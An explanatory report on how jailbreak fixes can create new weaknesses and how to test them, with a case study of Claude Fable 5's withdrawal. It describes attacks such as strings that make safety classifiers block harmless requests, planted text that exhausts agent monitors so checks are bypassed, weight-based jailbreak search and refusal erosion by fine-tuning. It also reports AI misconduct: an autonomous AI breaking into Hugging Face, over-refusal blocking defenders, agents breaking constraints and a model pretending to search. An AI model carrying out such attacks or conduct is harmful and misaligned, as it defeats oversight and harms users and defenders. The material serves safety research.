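In *BiasJailbreak* (first titled *Do LLMs Have Political Correctness?*), Lee and Seong (2024) put harmful requests to models in a fictional frame and changed only the word describing the writer. On GPT-4o, the success rate differed by 20% between words for non-binary and cisgender people, and by 16% between words for white and black people. On average, GPT-4o complied 54.7% of the time when the word described a marginalised group, 41.9% when it described a privileged group and 46.0% when there was no such word. The trick therefore gives an attacker a modest advantage but isn't a jailbreak by itself.

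Lee and Seong blame safety training for the gap, but they didn't test the models before that training. They acknowledge that such biases can also come from the original training text or the system prompt, and that the source is hard to pinpoint. To support their explanation, researchers would need to run the same prompts on versions from before and after safety training and find a wider gap in the later ones.

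Another experiment in the paper is better evidence of a fix that backfired. Lee and Seong added several published protective texts to Llama-2's prompts. One of them was RPO, which later failed against adaptive attackers in tests by Nasr and colleagues. With RPO, the attack success rate rose from 28.1% to 56.0% for marginalised groups and from 19.3% to 49.8% for privileged ones. The model was the same with and without the text, so random differences in training can't explain the increase. But Lee and Seong tested RPO on only one old model with one kind of prompt, and they don't explain why it made attacks more successful.

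The paper's protective text narrowed the gap in jailbreak success rates between groups on all three models tested. On Llama-2 it lowered both rates. On Qwen2 it narrowed the gap partly by raising the rate for privileged groups from 16.7% to 19.0%. The average for the two groups stayed about the same, so a fix can make a model fairer without making it safer.

### Setting off a classifier on purpose

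A classifier that blocks harmful text also gives attackers a way to block harmless text. An attacker who can plant a few words in someone else's prompts, for example by tampering with a saved template, may be able to make the classifier reject everything that person asks. Security specialists call this a denial-of-service attack. It isn't a jailbreak, because the attacker gets no forbidden help, but the safeguard creates the weakness, since the planted words work by triggering the classifier.

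Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used an automated search to find text that makes safeguards block harmless requests. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The search used the classifier's weights, which anyone can download. Strings found without the weights still made it block about 85% when placed at the start or end of the prompt. GPT-4o was much less susceptible, blocking no more than 15.5% of requests.

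Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable to the attack. When the planted text appeared at a random place in the prompt, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time on the first version and 83.5% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had given too little attention to this kind of attack. The two existing defences they tried made the attack less effective, but the classifier then caught less than 30% of harmful text.

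In one real case, Anthropic itself published a string that made Claude refuse, so nobody had to search for one. The documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers the string so that they could test how their software handled refusals. Other people realised that they could put it in a file or web page to stop Claude from reading it. In *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr describes trying this on web pages with mixed results, partly because Claude often read a stored copy of the page instead. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* cites malware that used the technique. Anthropic had fixed the behaviour by May 2026.

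With AI agents, this kind of attack can bypass the safeguard. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks on language models that check what an agent is doing. The attacker plants text in a document the agent will read, and the text makes the checking model reason for 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. If the check runs out of time, the attack either stops the agent from working or bypasses the safeguard, depending on whether the developer built the system to block all actions or let them through unchecked.

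### Refusals that hindered Hugging Face's defenders

Refusals can also help an attacker who does nothing to trigger them. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

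Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attacker data left the company.

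Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only a model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable.

This could reasonably be called a drawback of the safeguards rather than a vulnerability, because the intruders did nothing to cause the refusals and the defenders soon found another model. Exploit code looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

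But an attacker who knows that the defenders' tools will refuse can count on extra time, and could plant text in the logs to make a refusal more likely. The over-refusal that *PatchBench* measures is normally a drawback, as are the false positives that followed Anthropic's fix to Claude Fable 5. These errors become a vulnerability when attackers can use them against someone, either by causing them or by planning for them. Malware that carries Claude's refusal string already does this. The refusals at Hugging Face were a drawback that a future intruder could exploit.

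*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a commentary on the incident, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. Analysing an attack log isn't a criminal request, but the provider has to know who is asking. Giving security teams wider access would help if they are vetted before an emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers. It isn't known whether a recent fix caused the refusals or earlier safeguards would have blocked the same logs, because nobody has published a comparison.

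### Training against one attack and weakening resistance to another

Researchers noticed this problem in image recognition before chatbots were common. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, in a simple statistical setting, a model can't be fully robust to several kinds of attack at once.

Intuitively, a model can recognise an image from one strong clue or from many faint ones. An attacker who slightly alters every pixel can wipe out the faint clues, so training against that attack teaches the model to rely on the strong clue. The model is then more exposed to an attacker who makes one large change in the right place. Tramèr and Boneh saw similar trade-offs in real image models. A model they trained to recognise handwritten digits under three kinds of attack was right only about half the time.

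The proof doesn't settle the question for language models because they differ too much from image classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a partial parallel in models that rank or grade text. Training them against attacks that swap words consistently improved their resistance to those attacks. It often had a weak or mixed effect on their resistance to attacks that insert new content, and sometimes reduced it.

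*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. It allowed each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success after extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 98% | 75% |
| Known jailbreak templates | 86% | 83% |
| Automated search that uses the model's weights | 36% | 67% |

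The training helped against rewritten prompts but made the automated search nearly twice as successful. An attacker who could use the best of these methods would still have succeeded less often, 83% of the time instead of 98%. The fix was therefore worth having, even though it seems to have created a weakness. The automated search mainly threatens open models because it requires access to the weights, though text it found on one small model also worked on another in 15% of cases.

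Ehghaghi and colleagues' explanation amounts to mismatched generalisation, because the safety training used natural-language attacks while the search produces odd strings. That would explain why the training didn't help against the search, but not why it made the model weaker. They also had no control model, so some of the change may have come from retraining in general.

In *Safety Paradox*, Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that exploits a model's ability to recognise harmful answers. After they trained four small open models to judge harm more accurately, the attack succeeded more often on all four. Its success rate rose from 81.1% to 90.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.6% to 31.2% on Falcon3-7B, with smaller rises on two Qwen models.

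The researchers also trained a copy of each model on the same examples but rewarded its judgements at random. These copies became worse at judging harm, and the attack succeeded less often on all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate fell to 24.4%. Both sets of copies had the same kind of training, so retraining alone is unlikely to explain the difference. An ordinary safety test would have missed the problem, because plain harmful requests succeeded against the improved Llama model 2.9% of the time, the same rate as before its training.

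Hoang and colleagues explain this with a formula from basic probability:

odds that the attack succeeds = *J* × odds of a harmful answer without it

Here *J* is how often the model flags harmful answers divided by how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose the model would give a harmful answer 1% of the time. The attack should then succeed about 9% of the time if *J* is 10 and about 50% of the time if *J* is 100.

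The formula applies fully only if everything a model knows about harm carries over to what it writes, which is a strong assumption. The attack succeeded 99.0% of the time on the chat version of GPT-5 but only 33.7% on the main version, so a model's other features probably matter too. Developers need to test this kind of attack after improving a model's judgement, but the risk is not a reason to keep models ignorant of harm.

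### Later training that erodes earlier safety

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to refuse, and any fix that involves retraining adds another round. Qi and colleagues had already shown that training Llama-2 to summarise chats could weaken its refusals. Ehghaghi and colleagues tracked a similar loss through the normal development of Tülu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

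| Latest stage of training | Jailbreak templates | Prompts rewritten by a model | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers, including refusals | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Preferences between pairs of answers | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | 90% | 79% | 54% |

This is good evidence of erosion, because it follows one model from stage to stage and all three attacks became more successful. Tülu's developers had also noticed a loss of safety after the later stages. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports a similar pattern across other small models. Those trained only on example answers were mostly 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts that also went through a preference stage.

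Training a model on even a little harmless data can make it much less safe. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes training Llama-2's chat version on 100 harmless examples that mostly asked for lists. The model's score on a test of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.3%. Training it on 100 deliberately harmful examples was not much worse, raising the score to 75%.

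Fine-tuning also weakened refusals more when the original safety examples resembled the later task, with attack success up to 10.33% higher than when they didn't. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* suggests that refusals learned from a narrow set of examples are easier to overwrite. A developer who builds a fix from a few hundred similar prompts should therefore check whether it still works after the next round of training.

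This kind of erosion is accidental, but safeguards can also be removed on purpose. In one experiment, Microsoft researchers rewarded 15 open models for complying with a single, fairly mild request to write fake news, and the models became more willing to help with many unrelated kinds of harm. The experiment shows how easily someone with access to a model's weights can undo its refusals, but it didn't measure how often ordinary updates do so.

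The evidence for larger models comes mostly from comparisons between generations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke its constraints less often in five families and more often in four, with increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. The scenarios tested how agents behave when pursuing a goal, not how they respond to jailbreaks.

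In jailbreak tests on the much smaller Gemma models, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* treats these figures only as a sign of the direction of change, because the researchers ran each test just three times. Generations also differ in data, size and training, so comparing them can show that safety got worse but not that a particular fix caused it.

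### Faulty fixes in ordinary software

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the figure was 39%.

Unfamiliarity with the code was one likely reason for the incorrect fixes. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of them. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines chains of faults in which the fix for one regression accidentally introduced another.

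There is no comparable rate for jailbreak fixes. Meng and colleagues found that 16 of the 18 models they modified got significantly worse on at least one other risk. That figure can't be compared with the software rates because it includes small increases in risk that users might never notice.

To measure how often fixes create weaknesses, a developer would have to attack its system with and without each of its past fixes. The best-controlled tests, by Meng and colleagues and by Hoang and colleagues, used retrained models with eight billion parameters or fewer. They show that a fix can create a weakness, but not how often this happens in the models most people use.

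## Testing a fix before it ships

A fix can leave the reported jailbreak working, miss its variants, block harmless requests or weaken another safeguard. No single test detects all of these problems, so a developer needs to run several checks, roughly in this order:

1. Reproduce the original failure on the system without the fix, and measure how often it happens.
2. Run the same prompt on the system with the fix.
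3. Try harmful variants of the prompt.
4. Try harmless requests that resemble it.
5. Rerun all earlier jailbreaks, in case the fix has undone an older one.
6. Measure the model's general ability.
7. Give the system to attackers who had no part in designing the fix.

If a check fails and the developer changes the fix, the earlier results come from an old version of the system, so the developer has to go back to the second step. This is one reason to leave the fresh attackers until last, since their time usually costs the most.

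### Reproducing the original failure

If a developer can't get a jailbreak to work before the fix, its failure afterwards isn't evidence that the fix worked. The test has to use the same system prompt, classifiers and type of account as the original report. Even then, the result may vary because the model's answers and many automated graders' verdicts are partly random.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four automated attacks on five open models and separated the randomness of the attacks from that of the grader. When they required the grader to judge a jailbreak harmful ten times out of ten, instead of just once, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rates didn't fall when they set the grader to always give its most likely verdict, so the drop came from the grader and not from the attacks. In the most extreme case, an attack's success rate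 was 86% with a consistent grader and 32% with a highly random one.

A developer should therefore turn off the grader's randomness but leave the model's at the setting users get. The rule for success also has to change, because Monteuuis and colleagues wanted to know which attacks work reliably, while a developer testing a fix needs to know whether the jailbreak ever works.

A grader can be wrong even when its results are consistent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, judged eight attacks on three small models in three ways. Attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a program that looked for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request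 back into English.

Missing a successful attack is more dangerous than counting a failed one as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes for an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, while the language model grader counted 56 in 150. A developer using that classifier could not have reproduced the failure and might have closed the report as a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which grader was right, so a developer should have people read a sample of the answers before relying on any grader.

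### How many tries a test needs

Suppose a jailbreak still works 5% of the time after a fix. If a tester tries it ten times, the chance that every try fails is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the tester would usually miss the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 59 tries, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

| How often the jailbreak works | Chance that 10 tries miss it | Tries needed for 95% detection |
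|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Before running the test, the developer has to decide which row matters. If a 1% success rate is acceptable for a minor jailbreak, a single success in 59 tries doesn't prove the fix failed, since a jailbreak that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 59 tries about 45% of the time. For help with a biological weapon, even 1% may be far too high, and 59 tries are too few.

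Grading errors also affect these numbers. The automated graders in FAR.AI's study of recombined jailbreaks missed 23.6% of real successes. With such a grader, a jailbreak that works 5% of the time would appear to work 3.8% of the time, and the tester would need 77 tries instead of 59. The same graders counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. At that rate, 59 tries on a perfectly fixed system would produce at least one false alarm about 75% of the time, so someone has to read every apparent success before rejecting a fix.

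The first extra attempts at a prompt are usually the most useful. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the rise in observed jailbreaks came when the researchers increased the number of answers per prompt from small to moderate. But repeating a prompt tests only that wording.

### PatchBench and its two scores

The third check is whether a fix covers enough, and the fourth is whether it covers too much. *PatchBench*, published in October 2026, measures both around the same jailbreak.

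The researchers started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections. They removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts, then gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. An automated classifier flagged 6,380 answers that seemed to give harmful help. The researchers ranked these, read the top 200 for each model, and kept the 50 clearest, which left 400 verified failures, each tied to a particular model. Starting from verified failures is sensible because a prompt the model already refuses can't show whether a fix works.

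Another language model then writes 29 prompts around each failure, which makes 30 with the original:

| Prompts | Number | What the fixed model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 1 | Refuse |
| Harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven changes to punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar | 19 | Refuse |
| Harmless requests with the same structure | 5 | Answer |
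| Harmless requests that reuse the alarming words | 5 | Answer |

For example, the original request might be "How do I break into my neighbour's house without anyone noticing?" A harmless request with the same structure might be "How do I decorate my friend's house without anyone noticing?" A harmless request with some of the same words might be "How often do burglars break into houses?"

The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts that the model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. Suppose that a fixed model refuses 18 of the harmful prompts and answers 6 of the harmless ones:

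correction = 18 ÷ 20 × 100 = 90

preservation = 6 ÷ 10 × 100 = 60

The fix stops most variants, but it blocks four in ten harmless requests of this kind. Averaging the two scores to 75 would hide the problem. It also helps to check which harmless requests the model refused. If they all share the jailbreak's structure, the training data probably needs more harmless examples in that format.

With ten harmless prompts, one refusal changes the preservation score by 10 points. The published results reduce this effect by averaging across 50 failures for each model, but a developer fixing a single jailbreak should write more than ten prompts.

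### Results for four steering methods

The researchers used the test on four methods of steering a model's internal activations. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. CAST does the same, but only when the activations resemble those that harmful requests produce. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the strength of the push for each prompt. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and the averages for the four small models in the main experiment. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

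| Method | Correction, Llama 8B | Preservation, Llama 8B | Change in general ability, Llama 8B | Average correction, four models | Average preservation, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.50 points | 79.8 | 89.7 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.81 points | 85.3 | 83.1 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.20 points | 90.2 | 51.5 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.07 points | 72.5 | 80.3 |

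CAST shows why a test of general ability isn't enough. On Llama 8B, it raised correction from 31.2 to 81.5 and lowered preservation from 97.1 to 70.8, but the score on the general ability exam fell by only 0.07 points. A developer who checked only the jailbreak and the exam would have concluded that the fix did almost no harm.

AlphaSteer showed the reverse pattern on Mistral 7B. It lowered preservation of the harmless neighbours only slightly, from 99.2 to 95.8, but cut the exam score by more than 10 points. Developers need both checks because a fix can damage answers close to the jailbreak, far from it, or both.

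In the first row of the table, Llama 8B refused 31.2% of the harmful prompts without any fix, even though it had failed on the original prompt in every set. Many jailbreaks stop working after a small change in wording. A developer who tested variants only after applying the fix would credit it with refusals the model was already making.

The methods that refused harmful prompts most often didn't always refuse harmless requests most often. AdaSteer and AST had almost the same correction score on Llama 8B, but AST refused many more harmless requests. The harmless requests that AlphaSteer refused on this model were mostly structured like harmful prompts, while AdaSteer also refused many that had only alarming words in common with them.

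These results cover one kind of fix, tested mostly on small models; the four in the main experiment had between three and eight billion parameters. The researchers also tried the methods on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion, and found a similar trade-off. AlphaSteer raised correction from 18.0 to 79.7 but lowered preservation from 98.6 to 74.8. The methods' relative strengths changed, however. AST, the most damaging on the small models, kept preservation at 94.5 on Scout but reached a correction score of only 62.5. The table is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for another model. It also doesn't show how well classifiers or refusal training would do, though the same test could be used on them.

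The test probably makes fixes look more effective than they are. The variants are mostly simple rewordings, so a fix with a high correction score might still fail against someone who changed the trick itself. The researchers also tuned the steering methods on other prompts of the same types as those in the test. And they collected the failures with the models' randomness turned off, which leaves out jailbreaks that work only occasionally.

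The scores are based on whether the model refused, not whether its answer was harmful, so a harmless but unhelpful answer to a harmful request counts as a failure. The automated grader's labels matched people's on 92.6% of 202 sampled answers, which is accurate enough to compare methods that differ by 20 points but not methods that differ by two.

### Rerunning earlier jailbreaks

A regression suite is a saved collection of tests that a developer reruns after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that the suite include past failures and run automatically whenever the model, its prompt templates or the documents it draws on change. Because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, the suite compares new results with earlier ones to find changes such as weaker refusals, instead of expecting identical text.

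Each entry needs the prompt, the settings under which it worked, and its success rate before the fix, which is needed to work out how many tries to run. At 59 tries each, a suite of 500 jailbreaks takes 29,500 runs. A developer can reduce the number of runs by spreading the tries over variants of a prompt. Ten variants with six tries each make 60 tries against the same fault, and they can also catch a fix that works only on the original wording. If the variants succeed about 5% of the time on average, these 60 tries are about as likely to detect the fault as 59 tries of one prompt.

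A fixed test suite becomes less informative as developers use it, most obviously because they train on it. An engineer who sees a prompt fail is likely to add it, or something like it, to the next round of training. The score then improves even if the model handles other prompts no better. MetaSecAlign withstood old attacks but rarely withstood adaptive ones, which shows how misleading such a score can be.

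Choosing among fixes can have a similar effect, even if nobody trains on the suite. Suppose a developer builds 20 candidate fixes that each let through 5% of attacks, and tests each on 100 prompts. There is about a 53% chance that at least one will appear to let through 1% or less. The developer will naturally choose that fix and report its score, though the fix is no better than the others.

Test suites also become too easy. On one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. OpenAI had dropped that test and a related one by the time it released GPT-6 Astra, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. A test that every model passes can no longer show which of two fixes is better, but it may be worth keeping because it can still reveal a regression.

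To find out whether a fix works beyond the attacks used in training, a developer has to hold some attacks back. It is better to hold back whole families, such as every jailbreak that uses role play or every one that uses a code, than individual prompts. If a suite contains 50 role-play jailbreaks and the developer trains on 25 of them, the other 25 will probably fail too, because they use the same trick. The model's score on a family it has never trained on better predicts how it will do against a method that nobody has invented yet.

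OpenAI tested Astra in long conversations with automated attackers that differed considerably from those it had used in training. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence than an improvement against familiar attackers would have been.

The drawback is that the model gets no training against the attack families held back for testing. Developers can limit this by holding back only a few families and replacing them regularly. Once a team has used a family to choose between several fixes, that family is no longer a fair test, so the team can train the model on it and hold back a newer one.

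*RACC* (2026) points out that static test suites can't cover new kinds of attack and don't measure how thoroughly they exercise a model's safety behaviour. It proposes measuring this from the model's internal activity, which could help developers notice when a suite's 500 prompts keep testing the same few things.

### Simulating ordinary use

All of these checks use prompts that someone chose. To estimate how a new model will behave with ordinary users, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. It removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts how many replies break each rule, and OpenAI uses the rates as a forecast. After release, it can compare the forecast with the actual rates.

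OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes using this method to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected about the same amount of forbidden content overall, but predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. These were the only changes in forbidden content that OpenAI considered statistically significant. It accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing several categories, so one of the two changes could easily be noise.

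To check the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with the model's real behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. An error of 1.5 means that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear as 15 or about 7. The check doesn't measure the error in forecasts for a new model, which people may use differently. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

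*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about forecasts, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations with earlier GPT-5 models. When the rate of some forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

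For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. In one very large error, it forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to correct.

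The method could be very useful for the fourth check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method could apply to any property of a model's behaviour. A developer could replay the same conversations with and without a fix and count the new refusals. A fix that blocked even one more harmless request in a thousand would produce about 100 extra refusals in 100,000 conversations.

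This method is much less useful for predicting jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and successful jailbreaks for the most serious harms are probably rarer than that. The sample may also leave out the people most likely to attempt these jailbreaks. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, software that uses the models directly, and users who had opted out, and someone seeking help with a weapon has good reasons to be in one of those groups.

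More fundamentally, the users in a replayed conversation can't respond to the new model. Suppose a fix stops a role-play jailbreak. When the developer replays old conversations, the role-play prompts fail, so the forecast rate of harmful answers drops. After release, attackers see the refusals and try something else, so the real rate falls by less, or not at all. In a long conversation, the attacker's later messages also respond to what the old model wrote. The researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no clear improvement in their estimates, but those estimates mostly concerned ordinary use. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, and developers still need people to attack the system to test it against attackers who adapt.

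### Giving the fix to fresh attackers

The tests of GPT-5.6 show how a fix can stop a known jailbreak while new attackers still succeed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, almost the same as without it, so the jailbreak hadn't made the model less capable. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved 0%.

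OpenAI also gave the system to the UK AI Security Institute for several rounds of testing, and worked on fixes between reports. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Before release, OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The drop to 0% was therefore an improvement against one attack but a poor predictor of how the system would handle others.

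Unlike real attackers, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that checks for harmful answers and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably have needed much longer. But this access is useful for testing a fix, because testers who know how the fix works can find its weak points quickly.

If skilled attackers always find a jailbreak, a developer can't wait for a round of testing in which they find none. A more realistic test is how much harder jailbreaks are to find after the fix. If attackers with the same skills and access needed two hours to find one before the fix and need forty afterwards, the fix has helped. If they still need two, the developer has probably blocked one prompt and left the underlying fault in place.

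## Handling a jailbreak report after release, with Claude Fable 5 as the example

Outsiders will find jailbreaks after release however carefully a developer tests a model, and some will report them. The developer then has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, decide whether a fix is worth its side effects, and tell anyone who needs to know. Anthropic had to do much of this in public in June 2026. It withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after release, when the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported jailbreak.

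| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the White House about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
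| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology safeguards |

### Fable 5's safeguards at launch

Testers from Anthropic, the US and UK governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had warned at launch that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or hard to produce, and to catch successful attackers through monitoring. For this reason it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, even though the policy has lost it some goodwill. When a report arrives, the developer can use the stored conversations to check whether anyone has already used the technique.

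Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, letting through only those that looked clearly safe. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers.

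0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* counts 11 known jailbreaks that still worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension interrupted the testing, so the true figure for Fable 5 was probably higher. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of test, so it has an interest in finding jailbreaks, but its figures suggest that Anthropic had blocked many old ones. The counts don't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

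### What Amazon's researchers reported

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but when they asked it to fix the code, it wrote patches. With some manual work, the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. This description comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to look for flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

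Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has said little on the record. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes its spokesperson telling reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a previously arranged White House call. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

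It isn't clear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Under the usual rules for reporting software flaws, the developer gets time to fix them before the finder tells others. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Amazon spoke to the White House, so Anthropic can't have had much time.

### The government's order and Anthropic's objection

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence before giving Fable or Mythos to any "foreign person", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign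 employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require such a review. His answers don't establish how much the jailbreak contributed to the decision.

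In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official says that the company's "recklessness" led to the controls. Officials also describe the jailbreak as far more serious than Anthropic does, saying it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and allowed only 90 minutes to withdraw the model, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

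Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Its objection is strong if the jailbreak was narrow and minor, since every developer's models have such jailbreaks, but much weaker if the officials were right that it unlocked Mythos's full abilities.

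### Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models

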